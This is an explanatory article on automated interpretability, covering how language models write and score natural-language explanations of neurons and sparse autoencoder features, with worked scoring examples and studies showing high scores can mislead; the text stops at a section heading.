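# Natural-language explanations of neurons and sparse autoencoder features, and why modules built from them fail to replace the originals

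## Neurons, sparse features and what an explanation claims

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in a phrase or a sentence, when a small part of another is active. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to write and then grade an explanation for every neuron in the older model GPT-2. Single neurons turned out to be hard to describe briefly, so most later work explains the features of sparse autoencoders instead. These features are artificial units that a second network extracts from the language model.

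Researchers still dispute how much of a unit's behaviour a phrase like "days of the week" captures. In the strictest test so far, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) replaced part of one layer of a model with a second language model that read only explanations and text. The original model then predicted text about as badly as it did with that layer's output deleted.

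### Inside one layer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which hold a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and pass it through a stack of blocks. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block as two additions, here slightly simplified:

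$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feedforward layer, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both only ever add to the running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. (In Pythia, a family of small open models common in this research, the two parts read the same input and run side by side.)

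The feedforward layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is one neuron's activation at the current token. The activation sets how much of the neuron's fixed output direction is added to the residual stream. Since the input vector already carries information from earlier tokens, a neuron can be active at "May" the month and inactive at "may" the verb.

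Researchers use cross-entropy loss to measure how well the whole model predicts text. The loss at each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Pythia 160M, the model in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, had a loss of 3.19 nats per token on their texts, the same as guessing evenly among about 24 tokens.

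### Why neurons resist short descriptions

Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a short phrase may not be enough to explain one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An accurate explanation of this neuron would have to be a list, with no guarantee that the list was complete. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that experimenters have also found polysemanticity in biological brains, and that it undercut an early hope, borrowed from neuroscience, that the single neuron is the natural unit to study.

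One suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction spread across many neurons. This can work if few of the features occur at once. Bricken and colleagues also give a toy case in which polysemanticity lowers the loss without any superposition. A model has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Better training is therefore unlikely to produce neurons with one meaning each, so researchers looked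 for a different unit to interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector from inside the model, re-expresses it as a few active features out of many thousands, and rebuilds the vector from those few. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

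The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for one feature, and TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero. The resulting entries of $z$ are the features' activations. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's fixed direction, and the output $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and instead penalised large activations, which also shrank the activations of features that should have been active.

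Because the SAE can use so few features on each token, it does best when its features match recurring patterns. Many of these patterns are easy to recognise. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another active on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

A transcoder has nearly the same structure and a different target. It takes the *input* of a feedforward layer and learns to predict the layer's *output*. Paulo and Belrose's version is

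$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

where $W_1$ belongs to the encoder and $W_2$ to the decoder, and the extra term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ carries a purely linear share of the layer's work straight across, so that the features need not. The change of target matters because a transcoder can take over the layer's job, while an SAE can only hand back an approximate copy of something the model has already computed. The takeover is not free. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, put a transcoder of this design into Pythia 160M and saw the loss rise by 0.73 percent, before any explanation entered the picture.

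Paulo and Belrose's transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at each token, so the average feature is inactive at 999 of every 1,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues say SAEs usually have 16,384 to 262,144 features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Nobody can read through that many features by hand, so researchers are interested in having a language model do it.

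### Removing a part to see what it was worth

To find out how much a model depends on some part, researchers overwrite the part's output and measure the loss again. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a large body of text, the same at every token. Both remove the output's information about the particular text, but mean ablation preserves a constant offset that later layers may depend on, so it usually raises the loss less. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose initialize their transcoder as a mean ablation, with $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the layer's average output, and training improves on that.

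Ablation also gives a scale for judging replacements. If the intact model has loss $L_0$, ablating a part raises it to $L_A$, and a replacement for the part yields $L_R$, then the loss recovered is $(L_A - L_R)/(L_A - L_0)$. This fraction can be high even when the replacement makes the model much worse. When Gao and colleagues substituted their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zero ablation, yet the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Zeroing the whole residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Zeroing one feedforward layer removes only one of the many terms summed in the residual stream, so it raises the loss much less, and a replacement for that layer has a harder baseline to beat.

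### An explanation is a prediction about every text

A description such as "this unit fires on days of the week" is better treated as a hypothesis than as a label, as Sharkey and colleagues do with all such descriptions, and the hypothesis covers every text the model could be given. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) adopts the strict reading, on which the unit is active on "all and only" the strings that refer to the concept. On that reading, the description still does not settle whether the unit fires on "Mon.", the French "mardi" or the character Friday in *Robinson Crusoe*. It also does not specify how strongly the unit activates, although the decoder multiplies by that value. The description covers only when the unit is active, and any claim about the unit's effect on the model's output needs its own evidence.

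Suppose someone checks the weekday explanation against 100,000 tokens and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts active | 80 | 999 |
| Explanation predicts inactive | 20 | 98,901 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of active cases that the explanation predicts as active (80 of 100, or 80 percent). Specificity is the share of inactive cases that it predicts as inactive (98,901 of 99,900, or 99 percent). Precision is the share of cases predicted as active that are truly active (80 of 1,079, or 7.4 percent).

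The 99 percent and 7.4 percent figures reflect the same mistakes. Inactive cases outnumber active ones by 999 to 1, so a 1 percent error rate among them produces far more false positives than true positives. Paulo and Belrose make a similar calculation across features at a single token. With 32,768 features and 99 percent specificity, about 320 features would be predicted active when only 32 should be.

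An overly broad explanation can easily have high sensitivity and still predict activity where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word *stop*" covers those cases, but it also predicts activity at every other "stop".

Real units are messier than the table. Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that they took to stand for Arabic script, chosen partly because a program can recognise Arabic characters without human judgement. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the model's training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. As a prediction of the feature, "Arabic script" has a sensitivity of 81 percent. (Bricken and colleagues report this figure under specificity because they grade the feature as a detector of Arabic, whereas the definitions above grade the phrase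 as a predictor of the feature.) The Arabic share ranges from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation exceeds 5, so the phrase fits the strong activations far better than the weak ones. The phrase also predicts activity where there is none. In several examples the feature is off at the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature is on instead.

Researchers usually check an explanation by giving it to a person or a model along with some texts, asking them to predict where the unit is active, and comparing the predictions with the recorded activations. The result depends on which texts the researchers pick.

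A stricter check puts the prediction in the unit's place. If $z_i$ is a feature's true activation at a token, $\hat{z}_i$ the activation predicted from its explanation, and $d_i$ its decoder direction, then the substitution changes the transcoder's output by

$$(\hat{z}_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

A false positive adds a direction that does not belong at that token, a miss leaves one out, and predicting the wrong strength at the right token is also an error. When predictions replace many features at once, the rest of the model receives the sum of these errors. If the experimenter runs ordinary text through the altered model, inactive cases make up the vast majority, as they normally do, and the rise in loss weights each error by how much it harms the model's output. An error in a direction that later layers hardly use will barely raise the loss. This seems like the right way to count errors, at least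 if the aim is to describe what the model computes.

### Why anyone hoped to rewrite a network in words

That aim is older than the tools, and Paulo and Belrose name two proposals from writing on AI safety as its forerunners. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gave his reading of what Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought about the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). One idea was "microscope AI", in which people would train a predictive model, look inside it to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of building a system that acts in the world. A microscope version of Google Translate would give its users the linguistic knowledge stored inside it rather than translations. On Hubinger's account, Olah pictured the work as a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into human-readable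 code, which might be as long as the whole Linux kernel but would be faithful to the original. He also thought that microscope AI was unlikely to compete with systems that act.

Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) starts from a different problem. Suppose that every husky in a labelled set of dog photographs stands on snow. A network may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky", and fail on a husky on grass. Barnes's proposal is to search for written instructions $z$ that maximise

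$$\log P(z) + \sum_j \log P(y_j \mid x_j, z)$$

where the first term is how plausible people find the instructions, and the second is how probable people who follow them consider each known label $y_j$ for its photograph $x_j$. "A husky looks quite like a wolf" beats the rule about white pixels on the first term and ties with it on the second. People then use the winning instructions to label new photographs.

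Because a full set of instructions might be impossibly long, Barnes also considered letting $z$ be a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Automated interpretability now produces similar notes. Barnes recognized that such notes could be wrong, since the label "husky detector" would fit the training photographs as well as the correct label, "snow detector", but hoped people would notice when the wiring made no sense under the labels. For instructions in plain text, the biggest problem Barnes listed was that language might be unable to convey some kinds of knowledge at any reasonable length.

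## How explanations are written and scored

Barnes hoped that people would catch the wrong notes, but Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to check explanations, and later work has mostly kept their procedure. Researchers record a unit's activations over a large body of text and show an explainer some passages that activate the unit. A scorer then uses the explanation to predict where the unit is active in other passages. Since 2023, researchers have mainly changed which passages they pick and what kind of prediction they ask for.

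### GPT-4 on 307,200 neurons

Bills and colleagues set out to explain GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data through the model and kept, for each neuron, the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. (*Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.) The explainer received the excerpts one token per line, each token followed by a tab and the neuron's activation on that token.

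That layout takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text, and people find it hard to read. Lee and colleagues instead showed each excerpt as ordinary text, followed by a list of its most strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the mean score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the two layouts were statistically indistinguishable (0.121 and 0.124), so the layout seems to matter mostly for weaker explainers.

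For scoring, GPT-4 acted as the simulator. Given only the explanation and a new excerpt, it assigned a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10 as the activation at each token. The simulated activation is the average of those numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true and simulated activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

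Here $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. The sums run over the pooled tokens of all the scoring excerpts. A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the true ones, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that multiplying every prediction by a positive constant, or adding a constant to every prediction, doesn't change the score. The simulator's predictions therefore don't have to match the unit's actual scale, but the outputs of a module that replaces the unit do.

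Random excerpts alone make a poor test because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones. According to Atkinson and Feucht, they also wanted these scores to show how well the method would work if someone solved the problem of polysemantic neurons. Bills and colleagues treated correlation as a proxy for a score that takes more compute because it feeds the simulated activations back into the model.

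### Mostly low scores

When OpenAI announced the work, it reported that over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. It called most of these neurons "not very interesting" and acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Chen found a mean top-and-random score of 0.160 for 400 neurons sampled from the released data. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance and a score of 0.16 to less than 3 percent.

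Bills and colleagues found that scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the subject model got larger. Scores rose slowly with the size of the explainer model. They also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and then revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. People still wrote better explanations than GPT-4 and were better at simulating activations.

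Another experiment suggested that the neuron itself was part of the problem. Bills and colleagues started from a random direction in layer 10, wrote an explanation for it, and adjusted the direction so that its activations matched the simulated ones more closely. They then explained the adjusted direction and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favored the directions, because the procedure selected them for high scores. Even so, the experiment showed that GPT-2 XL contains directions whose activations can be predicted fairly well from a short phrase, and that these directions seldom coincide with single neurons.

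### One sparse feature, from text to explanation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions without searching for ones that are easy to explain. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) adapted the procedure to these directions. One of its examples is a feature that responds to the word "buffer" and some related words. The feature comes from an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B model.

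The explainer works from examples of text where a feature is active, so the first step is to record activations. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in batches of 256 and recorded where each feature was active. In the average layer, 15 percent of this SAE's features were never active, and 30 percent (including those) were active no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a body of text closer to the SAE's training data, the shares fell to 1 and 15 percent.

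The explainer receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each, and Paulo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them. Top sampling takes the passages with the highest activations, the method Bills and colleagues had used. Random sampling draws from all the passages on which the feature is active. Quantile sampling sorts those passages by activation, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles) and takes the same number from each. Bricken and colleagues had already drawn passages from different quantiles for their explainer in 2023.

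The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives each passage with double angle brackets around the active tokens, followed by a list of those tokens' activations. Paulo and colleagues prompt it to look for what the passages have in common, keep the explanation short, and avoid listing several possible explanations. They estimate that explaining a million features at these settings costs $200.

Given the passages that most strongly activate the "buffer" feature, the explainer described "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", whether in physical barriers, chemistry or computing. Given passages from the whole range of activation strengths, it kept the idea of separation and added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, words the feature also responds to, though apparently less strongly. A scorer could tell active from inactive passages 74 percent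 of the time with the first explanation and 93 percent with the second.

Wider sampling can also backfire. The top passages for another feature clearly concerned food and leftovers, and an explanation based on them scored 89 percent. Passages from the whole range led the explainer to write vaguely about words near prepositions and articles, and this explanation scored 54 percent, hardly better than guessing. The median scores over a test set of features favour wider sampling, but not by much. (Detection and fuzzing are two accuracy scores on which guessing gives 0.5.)

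| Passages shown to the explainer | Median detection | Median fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random active passages | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Equal numbers from each decile | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Explanations written from top passages had higher specificity but lower sensitivity, a trade-off the medians don't show. Their sensitivity also fell faster as activations got weaker. Paulo and colleagues note that testing explanations only on the most strongly activating passages would miss this loss of sensitivity.

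Other changes to the prompt mattered even less. Going from 10 passages to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and a further 20 passages did not raise it further. Asking the explainer to reason step by step made it slower but did not clearly improve its explanations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues also replaced the simulation score. A sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere, so they argue that a very simple predictor would capture most of its variance. It would predict zero where the explanation implies that the feature is inactive, and the feature's average nonzero activation where the explanation implies that it is active. On this view, an explanation mainly needs to distinguish active cases from inactive ones, so the scorer can answer yes or no.

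In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked passages in shuffled order. It returns a list with a 1 for each passage it judges to contain what the explanation describes and a 0 for each of the others. It does not have to identify which token activates the feature.

Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. In correct items, the feature is active on the marked tokens. In the first version of its pipeline (July 2024), the research group EleutherAI made incorrect items by marking random inactive tokens in passages where the feature was active elsewhere. Later versions mark tokens in passages where the feature is never active.

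Both tests use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{active cases}} + \frac{\text{true negatives}}{\text{inactive cases}}\right)$$

A scorer that always answers yes gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, as does one that guesses. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on 100 active passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 inactive ones. Because the two groups are the same size, balanced accuracy equals the fraction of correct answers.

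The formula gives inactive cases half the weight, however common they are in real text. The hypothetical weekday explanation from the previous section, with 80 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, has a balanced accuracy of 0.895. If "active" counts as 1 and "inactive" as 0, its correlation over the same 100,000 tokens is only 0.24, because its precision is low.

By these measures, SAE features are much easier to explain than neurons. For a fairer comparison, Paulo and colleagues made the neurons sparse too, by counting only the 32 most active ones at each token.

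| Units explained | Median detection | Median fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.54 | 0.55 |
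| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Whether language models matched a person at writing explanations depended on the score. For 100 features, explanations written by a person and by Llama 3.1 70B had the same median detection score, 0.74, but the person's explanations scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 against 0.29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also matched the person on detection and scored lower on simulation, at 0.30. Language models had therefore caught up with people at describing which passages activate a feature, but perhaps not at describing where in the passage it activates and how strongly. This fits OpenAI's 2023 finding, which was also based on simulation.

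Across 800 explanations, fuzzing and simulation ranked features similarly (a rank correlation of 0.75), as expected, since both scores depend on individual tokens. Detection and simulation agreed less, at 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well explanations fitted passages, and these ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The ratings correlated much less, at a little over 0.3, with two other scores. One measures the similarity between vector representations of the explanation and the passage, and the other measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict the passage's text.

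The scores disagree because they come from different tasks. One feature's explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked links from marked words that were not links, while the simulator had to find the part of each link where the feature was active. Another feature's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it fitted marked tokens such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection because nearly any passage contains such a verb. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

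Cost was the other reason for the new tests. With 100 passages per feature and Llama 3.1 70B doing the scoring, they estimated these prices for 100,000 features:

| Score | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens in one pass | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

The one-pass form of simulation requires the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt. Providers of the leading closed models do not release these, so simulations with those models have to use the slower form.

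### Why simulation favours recall

In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that GPT-4's explanations were too broad. EleutherAI uses the similar SAE feature from the previous section to argue that simulation scoring can give such explanations high scores, because the simulator can predict activity at every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

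The correlation formula does penalise false positives. When true and predicted activations are both simply on or off, and "on" is rare in both, the correlation is close to

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

so low precision hurts as much as low sensitivity. The bias comes from the passages. Suppose that in ordinary text one "stop" in five activates the feature, half of those after "don't" and half after "can't" (the proportions are invented). Now compare ordinary text with a set of passages that researchers picked because the feature is active in them, and which contain hardly any other uses of "stop":

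| Explanation | Correlation on ordinary text | Correlation on picked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | √(0.2 × 1) = 0.45 | about 1 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71 | √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71 |

The overly broad explanation scores worse than the narrow one on ordinary text but better on the picked passages, which give it almost no chance to be wrong. The narrow explanation's misses lower its score on both. Adding random passages changes little, since few of them contain the word "stop". Detection has a milder form of the same problem, as EleutherAI concedes, because its inactive passages are also random and rarely resemble the active ones.

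Human evaluations often share the bias. Most ask only whether an explanation matches a unit's top-activating inputs, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. People may also rate explanations generously. In a study by Lee and colleagues, five of the researchers rated explanations while viewing each neuron's activations, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation. They gave GPT-4's explanations about 4.4 out of 5. The neurons they rated came from a better-explained group, and neurons from that group had a mean simulation score of about 0.23 with GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

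A direct test of precision is to write new text that fits the explanation and see whether the unit responds. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten such passages per explanation and found that for a significant fraction of explanations, the passages did not activate the feature. The explanations may have left out necessary context, or the model may have written poor examples.

Singh, Hsu and colleagues had built a similar test into their 2023 method SASC, short for "summarize and score". It works on any function that takes text and returns a number, including the response of a small brain region measured in a scanner. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, SASC finds the short word sequences that produce the strongest response and has a language model summarise them. The same model then writes new text to fit the summary. The score is the average response to this text minus the average response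 to unrelated text, in standard deviations. SASC recovered the right description 88 percent of the time on artificial functions with known descriptions, and about 67 percent with added noise or a restricted body of text.

Automatic labelling of units came from computer vision. *Network Dissection* (2017) compared the image regions that activate a unit with regions that people had labelled, so it could find only concepts that had been labelled. MILAN (2022) instead wrote free-form descriptions and chose the one with the highest pointwise mutual information with the regions that activate the unit. This favours wording that is more likely for those regions than in general, so a generic description such as "an object" scores poorly even when it is true.

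### The tools in use in 2026

Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as delphi, an open-source library that is still in use. It builds the passages from recorded activations, runs the explainer, and computes detection and fuzzing scores.

Neuronpedia is a public website with a page for each feature of many SAEs. For example, the page for feature 6973 of one GPT-2 Small autoencoder shows the explanation "numerical data or statistics", the model that wrote it (GPT-4o mini) and the prompt format. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page describes this format as a modified version of OpenAI's 2023 method. For some features, the site also stores fuzzing runs. According to Chen, each run includes the text of every item, the true activations and the scorer's yes-or-no answers, but not which tokens were marked. Chen reconstructed the marks for 1,001 of these runs and found that a simple rule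 could beat the scorers without using the explanations.

SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, computes a detection score using passages of 21 tokens. The feature's highest activation is usually in the middle of the passage, and no tokens are marked.

Researchers still use the GPT-2 XL data that OpenAI released in 2023, and Chen's 400 neurons came from it. The project description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, lists top-activating, quantile and random samples for each neuron, along with the explanations and their simulated activations. According to a correction in the description from August 2023, OpenAI had run the models with a slightly different version of their nonlinear function, which shifted the activations by a median of 0.009 in GPT-2 Small.

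### Scoring ten passages by hand

The passages and activations below are invented, but they follow the "buffer" feature and its two explanations, the narrow "something that separates or protects one thing from another" and the broad "words beginning with *buff*". To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only the bold token in each passage, whereas a real simulator would predict an activation for every token.

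| Passage | True activation | Predicted from narrow | Predicted from broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| a **buffer** between two armies | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| rinse it in **buffer** solution | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| data waiting in the **buffer** | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| my uncle, a film **buff** | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| an old episode of **Buffy** | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| a **shield** against the rain | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| lunch at the hotel **buffet** | 0 | 0 | 5 |
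| the **train** was late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| she **painted** the door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| early in **March** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column of activations sums to 30, so each has a mean of 3. For the narrow explanation, the products of the paired deviations from the mean sum to 113. The squared deviations sum to 136 for the true activations and 140 for the predicted ones, which gives

$$r = \frac{113}{\sqrt{136 \times 140}} = 0.82$$

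For the broad explanation the products sum to 60, and so do the squared deviations of its predictions:

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{136 \times 60}} = 0.66$$

For detection, any prediction above zero counts as a yes. The narrow explanation gives a yes for three of the five active passages and a no for four of the five inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.70. The broad explanation gives a yes for all five active passages and a no for four of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.90.

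The narrow explanation therefore scores higher than the broad one on correlation but lower on detection. It misses only "buff" and "Buffy", where the feature is weakly active, and small activations have little influence on a correlation. In detection, each of those misses counts as much as missing the first passage would. If the researchers had tested only on strong activations, leaving out those two passages, both explanations would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.90.

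## Why a high score does not show that an explanation is right

GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2 XL's neurons, and few of them scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, tested 300 of these high-scoring explanations on new sentences. When a sentence fitted the explanation, the neuron was inactive about a third of the time. Later studies found other reasons a score can mislead, including that some test items can be answered with a simple rule, without the explanation.

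### 300 high-scoring neurons on new sentences

Huang and colleagues picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and write a sentence around each one, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for words on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the explanation.

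The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. Most of the invalid ones came from explanations about spelling. GPT-3.5 handles spelling badly because it processes text as tokens rather than letters, so the researchers used a program to judge those cases.

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall (sensitivity) averaged 0.50. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean,

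$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and averaged 0.56. When the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so GPT-4's explanations do contain information about their neurons. As statements of when a neuron is active, though, they were wrong about a third of the cases they covered and left out half of the active ones.

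Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of only −0.1 with the original score. This is partly because all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The result suggests that differences near the top of the scale mean little, but it doesn't show that an explanation scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.2.

The test is also stricter than simulation. It counts a neuron as active at any value above zero, so a faint response matters as much as a strong one. It also gives a rare phrase the same weight as a common one. This is fair if an explanation is meant to cover every case. Someone who only wants to know what a neuron responds to most strongly might find the explanations more useful than you would expect from an F1 of 0.56.

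The errors were often informative. One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron was inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence that began "Thursday is usually reserved for". The weekdays it missed had no "on" before them, and it was consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". The neuron seems to respond partly to the preceding word, which the explanation doesn't mention. Another neuron, explained as "color-related words", was active on "shades of violet and pink" but not on "magenta".

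GPT-4 explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a negligible impact on the economy" and "a drastic impact on the economy". The neuron activated about as strongly for big changes as for small ones. GPT-4 had apparently received examples from one end of a scale and described only that end. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with misses, and at least six missed opposites in this way. Most of the other misses involved words unrelated to the explanation but related to one another, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

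The researchers also tried combining neurons with similar explanations. They trained a linear classifier on the neurons' activations to detect the concept, and compared it with a classifier that used random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons used | F1, neurons with similar explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

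Most of the 0.73 comes from using 16 numbers, since 16 random neurons do almost as well. The rise from 0.60 to 0.73 is therefore little evidence that the explanations pick out a group of neurons that share a concept.

### An error too rare to catch

Huang and colleagues use a simple case to show how an explanation can have a high simulation score but low precision. If a neuron is active only on "2000" and its explanation is "2000 and 2001", the explanation has a precision of 0.5 in a test with equal numbers of both years.

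The simulation score uses ten passages, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. If a fraction $n$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages exposes the error is

$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If 0.1 percent of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, none of them do, so the explanation can get a perfect score even if the simulator would be wrong about "2001".

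This calculation leaves out the five top passages, which all contain "2000". Since nearby years often appear together, some of these passages might also mention "2001" and expose the error. But if an error doesn't tend to appear alongside the cases the explanation gets right, finding it can take many random passages. If it occurs in 0.1 percent of passages, the scorer would need 693 of them for an even chance of seeing it once and about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. Testing sentences written from the explanation takes far fewer examples, because about half of them will contain "2001".

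### Scoring without reading the explanation

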